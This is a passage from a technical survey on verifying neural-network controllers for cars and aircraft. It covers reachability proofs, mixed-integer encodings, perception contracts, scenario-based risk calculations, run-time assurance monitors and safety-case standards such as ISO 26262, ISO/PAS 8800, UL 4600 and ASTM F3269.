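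The larger set must not be too crude. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the gap is between 28 and 32 metres. With perfect measurements and a gain of 1, the layer requires braking at 6.8 m/s² at the shorter gap and 5.2 m/s² at the longer one. A method that records only the range of gaps and the range of braking rates has to allow for a car that is 28 metres away and braking at 5.2 m/s², which never happens. Such impossible cases accumulate from step to step until the proof fails.

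Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, preserve more of the connection between state and command, and include the projection in the analysis. Their layer clips each command to an interval from a to b, which they write as two more network layers:

v = max(p − a, 0) + a, u = b − max(b − v, 0).

To keep braking between 0 and 8 m/s², the projection can clip the raw output p in two steps, v = max(0, p) and u = 8 − max(0, 8 − v). A raw output of 10 gives v = 10 and u = 8. The projection then uses the same function, max(0, x), as the rest of the network. The equation y = max(0, x) is equivalent to three linear or quadratic conditions, y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy. Hu and colleagues add up these conditions for all the units, each with its own weight, and combine them with a quadratic description of the starting set. They then find the weights that prove the tightest bound on the next state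 by solving a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues. The bound becomes the starting set for the next step.

They verified two simulated systems:

- A mass moving along a line has two state variables, position and speed. Its network had hidden layers of 10 and 5 units. From every start in a small box, the mass came within 0.25 of the target position and speed in six steps without breaking its speed limit.
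- A drone has six state variables. Its network had two hidden layers of 32 units. The drone started close to the edge of its permitted space and reached a target region after one second, or ten steps, within all its limits.

Both results are proofs about the closed loop, which testing sample flights could not provide. But the drone's starting positions covered only about 10 centimetres in each direction, and the proof covers only the first second. The method also needs linear dynamics and exact measurements, and it does not yet handle constraints that link several commands, which Hu and colleagues leave to future work. They report no computing times. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) adds new quadratic conditions for feedforward networks to this kind of program.

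### Encoding a layer as a mixed-integer program

A layer that solves a QP is harder to include than clipping, because its output has no short formula. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, replace the QP with its KKT conditions. All of these are linear except complementary slackness, which requires that either a limit's multiplier or its remaining margin be zero. A variable β that can only be 0 or 1 expresses this choice. For the one-variable layer with proposal p and limit z ≤ 1, the conditions become

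z − p + λ = 0, 0 ≤ λ ≤ Mβ, 0 ≤ 1 − z ≤ M(1 − β),

where M is a number larger than λ or 1 − z can ever be. With p = 1.2, only β = 1 has a solution, and with p = 0.7, only β = 0 does. Each unit of the form max(0, x) needs one such variable as well. The whole network then becomes a list of linear conditions on ordinary and 0-or-1 variables, and a mixed-integer solver can search all the states in a region for the worst case. Unlike Reach-SDP, this encoding is exact.

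The encoding requires the QP to have a solution for every input in the region. It also requires that the input change only the right-hand sides of the constraints, not the coefficients that multiply the output. Many barrier constraints don't meet this second requirement. In the car's condition, v(b/8 − 1) ≥ −αh, the speed v is an input and multiplies the braking b, which is the output, so a verifier would have to solve a harder class of problem or use an approximation.

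Schwan and colleagues verified controllers for a power converter with two state variables, current and voltage, and one command, the duty cycle, which runs from 0 to 1. One of the networks contained a QP with three variables, used to imitate a slower controller compactly, not to enforce a limit. The network's command differed from that controller's by up to 0.24, a large error on this scale, but they still proved with their solver that the converter settles at its operating point. The proof covered a very conservative region of starting states.

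Their other network illustrates assume-guarantee reasoning. They designed a robust controller that keeps the converter within its limits even if its commands are wrong by up to 0.1. They then trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units and a final clipping layer to imitate this controller. The solver proved that the network's command never differs from the robust controller's by more than 0.073. This is below 0.1, so the network also keeps the converter within its limits.

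Solving time grew exponentially with the number of units in the network, since each unit adds a 0-or-1 variable. Each inequality in a QP also adds one. This solving time is needed only before deployment. With the QP's solution worked out in advance, the network and QP together ran on an inexpensive microcontroller in at most 27.5 microseconds per command.

More recently verified systems are still small. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) verifies learned safety filters for four simulated tasks, including ones with a wheeled vehicle and a robot arm, with three to six inputs each. A network Q(s, u) labels a command u safe in state s if its value is zero or less. A solver checks that no state with a command labeled safe already breaks a limit, and that every command labeled safe leads to a state that has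 another such command. If the solver finds a counterexample, training continues on it.

Li and colleagues' network multiplies the outputs of two branches, each with two hidden layers of 32 units. Verification removed between 10% and 33% of the set that this network labelled safe, depending on the task. With a conventional network, it removed the entire set on all four tasks. Unlike the drone proof, which covers one second, Li and colleagues' proof has no time limit, but it still assumes that the model and the exact state are known.

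A camera adds far more inputs, since even a small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers. *GUARDIAN* (2026) covers part of this link by combining a safety filter with verified bounds on a perception network. For a given box of possible inputs, the verification bounds the network's output between two linear functions. These bounds can cover every small change that an attacker makes to an image. They don't show that the estimate from the unaltered image is correct, because nobody has a formula for how real objects, such as a lorry in the rain, appear in an image.

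### Perception contracts

A perception contract replaces that missing formula with a stated bound on how far the perception module's output may lie from the true state. Formally, the contract M gives a set of permitted readings M(s) for each state s. It must satisfy two conditions:

- **Conformance:** for every state in R and all the surroundings that the contract covers, the actual reading lies in M(s).
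- **Correctness:** for every state in R, any reading in M(s) leads to a command that keeps the machine in R.

For the car, M(s) could contain all gaps within 5 metres of the true one. Correctness is then a mathematical question about the layer and the vehicle model. An engineer can also use the correctness requirement to work out how accurate the camera software must be. Conformance depends on what cameras record in real weather, and researchers have so far tested it on data but not proved it.

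Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a contract to correct readings while the car drives. The car doesn't know its true state, so their program works out which states could have produced the current reading. It picks the riskiest of these that lies in R and gives it to the controller. If the reading is the distance to a lorry, this is the same as subtracting the error bound from that distance. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car in R if conformance holds.

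They learned the set of possible states from about 5,000 pairs of readings and true states, recorded in three hours of simulated driving. They then tested a cruise-control and lane-keeping system in 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect measurements, all 54 were safe. With the camera software, the car crashed or left its lane in 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and added only 2.8% to the average driving time.

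In each of the 12 remaining failures, the logged true state was at some point outside the predicted set, so conformance had failed and the theorem didn't apply. On separate test data, the predicted set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. This figure doesn't translate directly into a crash rate. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering method and none involved the simplest one, although all three controllers used the same camera software.

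The theorem also assumes that a command that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in every less risky one. This is harder to accept for steering than for braking. Braking hard enough for a gap of 25 metres is also enough for a gap of 35. But if the car could be near either edge of its lane, steering away from the left edge is wrong when the car is actually near the right one.

### Calculating risk for each driving condition

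A contract gives no information about the risk once it is violated. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, calculate that risk from measured error rates. They divide the machine's states into a finite number of cells and count how often the perception network gives each possible reading in each cell. From these counts, the controller and the dynamics, they calculate the probability of moving from any cell to any other, and so of reaching an error state within a given number of steps. The network's size doesn't matter, because the method uses only its readings.

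They repeat the count for each driving condition. A scenario is one condition lasting a fixed number of steps, and a sequence of scenarios represents a journey through changing conditions. One case study was TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental network for keeping an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. It classified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. An error here means that the aircraft is more than 8 metres off the centreline or more than 35° off course. The table gives the worst-case probability of an error in two scenarios of 20 steps each, for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing along it.

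| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random for each step | 30.7% |

The last row gives the risk calculated from all the images pooled together. It is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis in daylight and much too low for one that taxis in the dark. No actual journey has the pooled risk, because lighting doesn't change at random several times a minute.

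For longer journeys, Watson and colleagues prove a rule. Suppose every scenario has an error probability of at most ε from any permitted distribution of starting states, and an aircraft that avoids an error finishes with a permitted distribution again. Then the error probability over k scenarios is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

They showed that bright scenarios satisfy this with ε = 0.01. The bound is then 10% after ten scenarios and 63% after a hundred. If bright and dark scenarios can follow each other in any order, ε is 0.306 and the bound exceeds 50% after two scenarios.

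In the other case study, a simulated racing car, ε depended on the task. It was zero on straight track, so the car could drive any number of straight segments without an error, but including right turns raised it to 0.13. The rule can be very loose, partly because it allows for poor starting positions. For four right turns it gives a 43% chance of an error, while a direct calculation from a nearly centred start gives 6.9%.

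On an ordinary laptop, preparing the calculations took 80 seconds for TaxiNet and about six minutes for the racing car. Combining scenarios then took almost no time. Watson and colleagues warn that the high error probabilities come from rough models of the real systems, but the differences between bright and dark conditions are far too large to result from rounding into cells.

### Uncertain probabilities and new surroundings

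Error rates measured on a few hundred images are uncertain, so Peper and colleagues replace each probability with an interval that should contain the true value at a chosen confidence level. A verification program then looks for the most dangerous combination of probabilities within the intervals. The result is a nested guarantee, for example that with 95% confidence in the data, the machine is safe with a probability of at least 69%.

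The 69% comes from a simulated agent that had to reach a target despite noisy estimates of the target's position. Peper and colleagues divided the area into 576 cells and collected 200 estimates in each. Their model had about 16,000 transitions and took two minutes to build. The guaranteed probability of success ranged from 69% to 84%, depending on the starting point. Every run succeeded in four sets of 1,000 simulated runs, so the bound appears very cautious. However, a separate test in the same paper gives a bound of 99.98% for the same cell size and confidence level, which makes these figures hard to interpret.

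In the other case study, a small car used images to estimate its position as it climbed a hill. The bound was 99.9%, but this was for a car already close to the top and moving at full speed. The model had 1,008 cells for only two state variables and took five minutes to build. Each added variable multiplies the number of cells, so the method would need a different way of dividing the states to handle a real vehicle.

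Peper and colleagues also check whether the guarantee still applies in a new environment. They collect fresh data there and compute the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. This probability was 65% to 78% when the environment hadn't changed and zero when the estimates had a large constant error. The check is a useful warning signal, but it wasn't tested on smaller errors, which would have been harder to detect. The reported probabilities are also medians over all the cells, so the values could be much lower in up to half of them, including the most dangerous ones.

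### From frames to hours

Even a perception bound far more reliable than the 95% one discussed earlier can fail many times an hour. Suppose tests show that the car's 5-metre bound holds in 99.9% of frames, and the camera takes ten frames a second. That is 36,000 frames an hour, so the bound fails 36 times an hour on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of an hour without one is 0.999³⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

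Reducing the chance of any failure in an hour to 0.1% would require the bound to fail in no more than about one frame in 36 million. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 108 million independent frames without a failure, or 3,000 hours of driving.

The probability that something in the chain fails is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of each part at each step, whether or not the failures are related. A part with a valid proof adds nothing to this sum, however long the machine runs. A better proof for the constraint layer therefore can't compensate for a camera that violates its contract 36 times an hour.

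A broken contract doesn't always cause a crash, though. At 20 m/s, a car that fails to detect the lorry in one frame and holds its speed loses 2 metres of stopping margin. If the layer keeps 6 metres in reserve, the car can miss the lorry in any three frames of its approach and still stop in time. Suppose the approach lasts ten seconds, or 100 frames, and each frame has an independent 0.1% chance of a miss. The chance of four or more misses is then about four in a million, so tolerating a few errors makes the loop far more reliable than its camera.

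### Correlated errors

That calculation assumes that misses in different frames are independent, which is unrealistic for camera images. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so whatever hides the lorry in one frame will probably hide it in the next. Suppose the camera software detects every lorry except white ones against a bright sky, which it never detects, and these make up one approach in a thousand. It still misses the lorry in 0.1% of frames, but the car now crashes in 1,000 of every million approaches instead of about four, and a few metres of reserve would not prevent these crashes.

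The cruise-control tests by Miao and colleagues show how strongly failures can cluster. Without the correction, all 45 scenarios in the five worst kinds of weather were unsafe, while all nine in clear weather were safe. Watson and colleagues' method captures this clustering because it gives each scenario its own error rates. But within a scenario it treats the readings as independent once the state is known, so it would miss an error that persists because of a particular reflection or patch of tarmac.

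One remedy is to measure errors per approach instead of per frame. An engineer would record the largest error in each approach and set a bound that holds for nearly all approaches. Correlation between frames in the same approach is then no longer a problem, but 100 frames of the same lorry count as only one test. The figure of 3,000 hours above is therefore an underestimate if most frames resemble their neighbours.

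Restricting the conditions in which the machine operates also helps. TaxiNet's results support its use in bright light much more strongly than in the dark. An aircraft restricted to bright light needs a reliable way to detect fading light and a safe response to it. Watson and colleagues avoided the detection problem for their racing car by assuming that it could always identify which kind of track segment it was on.

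A second sensor helps to the extent that it fails for different reasons. If a camera and a radar each miss the lorry in 0.1% of frames, independently, both miss it in one frame in a million, or about once in 28 hours. If a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the radar miss the lorry, both miss it in at least one frame in 10,000, or about 3.6 times an hour. Tests of each sensor on its own can't distinguish these cases, so the engineer has to test both on the same approaches.

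## What a safety case for deployment would need

A manufacturer that wants to sell a car with a constrained network will have proofs for some parts of the car and test results for others. A safety case combines them into one argument. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

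The argument starts from a falsifiable claim. For the car approaching a stationary lorry, the claim might be that on dry motorways in daylight, at up to 20 m/s, the car hits a stationary vehicle in at most one approach in a million. The argument breaks this into smaller claims about the camera software, the constraint layer and the brakes, and explains why they imply the main one. Evidence such as a proof, test report or field record supports each smaller claim.

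A constraint layer's theorem is evidence for one of these smaller claims, but the safety case must also show that the theorem's conditions hold. HardNet-Aff satisfies its constraints if every input has a feasible output and the matrix A(x) has full row rank. Engineers can prove the rank condition on paper if they fix the matrix in advance, but they may have only tests if a network computes it from camera images. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, so the safety case needs evidence that the car's software computes the formula correctly with rounded numbers.

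### Hazards with and without a fault

Two ISO standards divide the hazards of a car's electronics by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory error that changes the braking command after the layer has computed it. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when the electronics work as designed, such as camera software missing a white lorry against a bright sky.

A constraint layer needs evidence under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Its proof assumes that the computer executes the program correctly, which ISO 26262 covers. The accuracy of the estimated gap and the choice of limits fall under ISO 21448, because a layer that works perfectly can still enforce the wrong constraint.

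The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is due for replacement. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* is a working draft for the third edition, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* reached the same stage in March 2026. The Part 7 draft excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing has failed. Other standards would therefore still have to cover cases where a system fails to detect a lorry without any malfunction.

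ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI in series-production vehicles. Its introduction explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on each product. The document therefore concentrates on how to build an assurance argument for a particular project. Several of its topics matter for a constraint layer:

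- **Output insufficiencies:** the document covers ways to restrict how often an AI system's outputs are inadequate. A layer's theorem would fit here.
- **Development tools:** the manufacturer needs grounds for trusting the software frameworks used to build the model. The solver library behind OptNet, which returned ordinary-looking numbers for contradictory constraints, illustrates why.
- **AI as a safety mechanism:** the guidance applies whether AI performs the driving function or protects against its failures. A safety filter with a learned barrier, like the one on the simulated racing car, would need its own argument.
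- **Operation:** the manufacturer must plan to collect data from cars in use and re-evaluate the argument periodically.

ISO lists this document for revision. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for a new series of full international standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* on definitions and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* on general requirements. Work on an ISO technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began in June 2026. These projects are too early in development to replace the 2024 guidance.

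UL 4600 covers the safety case for a whole vehicle that drives without human supervision, including any infrastructure, services and maintenance that the vehicle's safety depends on. According to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the standard's requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case, and it sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk. A manufacturer therefore has to choose and defend a target, such as one collision in a million approaches. A constraint layer is neither necessary nor sufficient for conformance.

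The latest edition of UL 4600 is still the third, from March 2023. In April 2026, the committee responsible for the standard was considering an annex with an example safety case, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a meeting notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). An example could help manufacturers because the standard prescribes the topics a safety case must address but leaves manufacturers to construct the argument.

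### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aircraft certification traditionally requires evidence, before flight, that every component works correctly, which is difficult to provide for a neural network. The standards body ASTM offers an alternative, called run-time assurance, in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). The manufacturer leaves the complex function, such as a neural network, uncertified and surrounds it with simpler components that meet the full certification standard. ASTM developed the practice mainly for uncrewed aircraft and lists the 2021 edition as active.

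Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe the design in the draft of that edition. It has four certified components:

- The **input manager** checks incoming data for consistency before the other components use it.
- The **safety monitor** watches the aircraft's behaviour, the network's output or both.
- The **recovery function** is a backup controller that keeps the aircraft in a safe state.
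- The **switch** transfers control to the recovery function when the monitor detects a problem.

All four must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If an error in that function could be catastrophic, a lightly tested monitor is not enough. The recovery function may perform less well than the network, but it has to be safe everywhere the network operates.

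This last condition leads to the idea of coverage, which means every situation in which the network may operate needs a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the machine safe. The designer must fill any gap in coverage or forbid the network from operating in that situation.

The same rule would limit a car's speed. Suppose the recovery function brakes at 8 m/s², and up to 0.3 seconds pass between a dangerous reading and full braking. At 20 m/s the car travels up to 6 metres in that time and needs another 25 metres to stop, so the monitor must act at a gap of 31 metres or more. On a bend where the driver can see only 25 metres ahead, a car travelling at 20 m/s might not stop in time. The highest speed from which it can always stop within 25 metres is about 17.7 m/s, so it has to slow to that speed before entering the bend.

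The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) focuses more directly on the AI itself. In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) lists what it expects as evidence that a system performs its function safely in its declared operating conditions. This includes robustness tests, controls on the training data, monitoring in service and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. A theorem about the output would add to this evidence but couldn't replace the data controls, because the learned estimates that define a constraint depend on the training data.

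EASA's rules are still in development. In November 2025, it published its first proposal for detailed specifications, which covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA issued draft guidance that adds advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Advanced automation is the most relevant category for a network that flies an aircraft by itself, because a person may have little or no chance to intervene in real time.

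### A layer inside the network or a monitor outside it

A constraint layer and a separate monitor can enforce the same limit, but they protect against different failures. Suppose the car's layer gets the gap from the camera software and assumes braking of 8 m/s². A monitor assumes the same braking and commands full braking when the gap becomes too short. It can get the gap from the camera software or measure it with its own radar.

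| Failure | Layer in the network | Monitor using the same camera software | Monitor with its own radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network proposes too little braking | Corrects it | Brakes | Brakes |
| The layer's solver returns a wrong command | No protection | Brakes | Brakes |
| The camera software misses the lorry | No protection | No protection | Brakes if the radar detects the lorry |
| A wet road reduces braking to 6 m/s² | No protection | Brakes too late | Brakes too late |
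| The radar reports a lorry that isn't there | Not affected | Not affected | Brakes unnecessarily |

The third row is probably the most important in driving. In Xiao and colleagues' driving simulations, wrong camera estimates appeared to cause most of the crashes that remained with a barrier layer. A monitor that used the same estimates would probably have missed many of the same crashes, even if its code were carefully certified. Separate code therefore provides little independence if it relies on the same perception network.

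The design in F3269 addresses this by treating the camera network's output as unassured data, which the monitor may use only after the input manager has checked it. The check could compare the network's estimate of the gap with a radar measurement. Checking only that the estimate is a plausible number wouldn't reveal that the network had missed a lorry.

A second sensor doesn't prevent a crash on the wet road. If the monitor acts at 31 metres and the full 0.3 seconds pass before the brakes respond, 25 metres remain. Braking at 6 m/s², the car hits the lorry at 10 m/s. Both designs fail because they share a wrong assumption about the brakes, and they would also share any mistake in the written limits. A manufacturer needs to look for shared assumptions as well as shared hardware.

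The monitor is easier to test than the camera network. If it takes only the gap and the speed, engineers can run its decision rule on every gap up to 200 metres and every speed up to 40 m/s, in steps of 0.1. That is about 800,000 cases, which a computer can check quickly. No comparable test could cover all the images the network might receive. But this tests only the monitor's rule, so the radar still needs tests in rain, under bridges and beside metal barriers.

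A layer can be small and testable too. Findeisen and colleagues' network and layer fit on a microcontroller, and the closed-form layers need no iterative solver. If the constraint doesn't depend on learned values, the theorem holds for any network weights, so a manufacturer could retrain the network without proving the layer correct again. F3269 similarly aims to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function with few changes to the certification.

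The layer usually performs better than a monitor that switches to emergency braking, because it can make a small correction at every step instead of interrupting the drive. A network trained with the layer can also learn to plan around the limits, as HardNet-Aff did in the unicycle experiment. A monitor that reads its radar ten times a second and gives one false alarm in a million readings would cause an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving, which is itself a hazard on a busy motorway.

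Switching back to the network can also cause problems. Nagarajan and colleagues warn that control may alternate rapidly between the network and the recovery function near the monitor's threshold. One remedy is to require a larger gap before returning control. For example, if the monitor triggered the recovery function at 31 metres, the network would regain control only at 40 metres.

The best design for a car is probably a constraint layer for ordinary driving and an independent monitor for when the layer or its inputs fail. Their limits must be compatible. At 20 m/s, the layer's original barrier permits a gap of 28 metres, but the monitor would start emergency braking at 31 metres. Adding the distance the car travels in 0.3 seconds to the layer's stopping distance would remove this conflict, and a further margin would prevent small measurement errors from triggering the monitor.

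In such a design, the layer's proof could still count towards certification. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a manufacturer can get partial credit for assurance work already done on the complex function, and need not treat it as a complete black box. Proven limits on the network's commands could reduce how often the monitor has to act, though the monitor would still have to meet the full assurance level.

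Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend a similar arrangement for vehicles that use large pre-trained models, in which a monitor supervises the learned controller and a verified backup can replace its commands. They also recommend that perception software report when its estimates are uncertain or it is operating outside its tested conditions. The backup could then take over before a wrong estimate reaches the constraint layer, but only when the software detects that uncertainty.

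### Deployed systems and published evidence

In comma.ai's openpilot, the limits are enforced by code separate from the neural network. This code is closer to an external monitor than to a constraint layer trained with the network. openpilot also relies on an alert driver, so it doesn't show how to make a safety case for a car without one. UL 4600 doesn't cover the driver's vigilance.

People also act as the backup in some of the aviation examples that Nagarajan and colleagues describe. In one experimental aircraft, a neural network learns in flight how the aircraft differs from its mathematical model, and a safety pilot can take over if the network malfunctions. In a design for a learning autopilot, a certified recovery function is the first backup and the pilot is the second. A cargo-drone project instead uses automatic flight termination if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, which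 keeps it away from populated places. This is a reasonable backup over empty land, but a car in traffic has no equivalent.

A safety case that relies on a human backup needs evidence that the backup will work. EASA asks for a workable role with training, alerts and a way to take control, and stresses that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough. A driver who takes two seconds to react at 20 m/s travels 40 metres before doing anything. The safety case must therefore show that the system gives the driver enough warning, or that its limits leave the driver enough time.

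Published research on learned driving offers less direct evidence about deployment. Guan and colleagues reviewed 114 works and other resources on end-to-end driving, selected from 432 records. They excluded proprietary systems with too few published technical details to compare, so the survey can't establish what safety checks commercial cars use. It lists real-world driving as one way to evaluate a system, but its six representative examples of evaluation are all public datasets or benchmarks.

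Some of these benchmarks measure how far a planned path lies from the one a human driver took in a recording. The car never follows the planned path, so the test can't show whether it would recover from its own mistakes. The distance can also be misleading. If the human passed a fallen branch on the left, a safe path on the right may be 3 metres from the recorded path, while a path only 30 centimetres from it may hit the branch. Guan and colleagues conclude that such measures alone provide limited evidence of safe driving.

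Simulations in which the car acts on its own commands are better evidence because they can reveal collisions and compounding errors, but their results still depend on how the cameras, vehicles and road users are simulated. Zheng and colleagues argue more broadly that a model's strong benchmark performance doesn't establish that the complete system will behave correctly or fail safely in unforeseen conditions. A benchmark result can support claims about the scenes tested, but the safety case also needs a reason to expect similar results on the road.

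### Claims that a layer's proof could support

The table sets out what a manufacturer could claim for the car approaching the lorry, from the narrowest claim to the broadest.

| Claim | What the proof contributes | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every output of the layer satisfies the written limits to within a stated tolerance | Most of the argument, for any network weights | A feasible output for every permitted input, correct code, and bounds on rounding and computing time |
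| Every command that reaches the brakes satisfies the limits | The starting point | Checks on later software and wiring, and a safe response when the layer fails |
| The car can always stop before a lorry at the reported distance | A proof that the safe set is invariant | Brake tests for different loads, tyres and road surfaces, and an allowance for delays |
| The car can always stop before the real lorry | A proof for every distance within the perception error bound | Tests of the largest error per approach in each kind of weather, and detection of conditions outside the tests |
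| The car is acceptably safe in its stated use | A small part of the argument | An analysis of all the hazards, a justified risk target, and evidence from road tests and cars in service |

The first two claims are realistic goals for many machines. The four-legged robot ANYmal, for example, can directly measure and control its torque and current. Engineers can test the motors and wiring on a bench, and the robot doesn't have to recognise an object in a camera image to stay within its limits. A claim that it won't exceed its limit on current could therefore rest largely on the layer's proof, unlike a claim that it won't injure a passer-by.

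The fourth claim is much harder to support because its evidence comes from real driving. Suppose the manufacturer allots half of its target to perception failures, so the camera's error bound may fail dangerously in at most one approach in two million. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about six million independent approaches without such a failure. Simulation could supply many of these approaches, but only if the manufacturer shows that simulated failures reliably predict real ones.

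Evidence also goes out of date. New tyres, a software update or a different camera can invalidate a test result even though the layer's theorem still holds. One useful signal in service is how often and how far the layer changes the network's raw output. If the layer corrected 2% of commands in testing but corrects 10% on a new route, the network may be encountering unfamiliar conditions. This signal would miss the white lorry that the camera never detects, because the layer would have nothing to correct. The manufacturer should therefore also record near misses, disagreements between sensors and interventions by the monitor or a driver.
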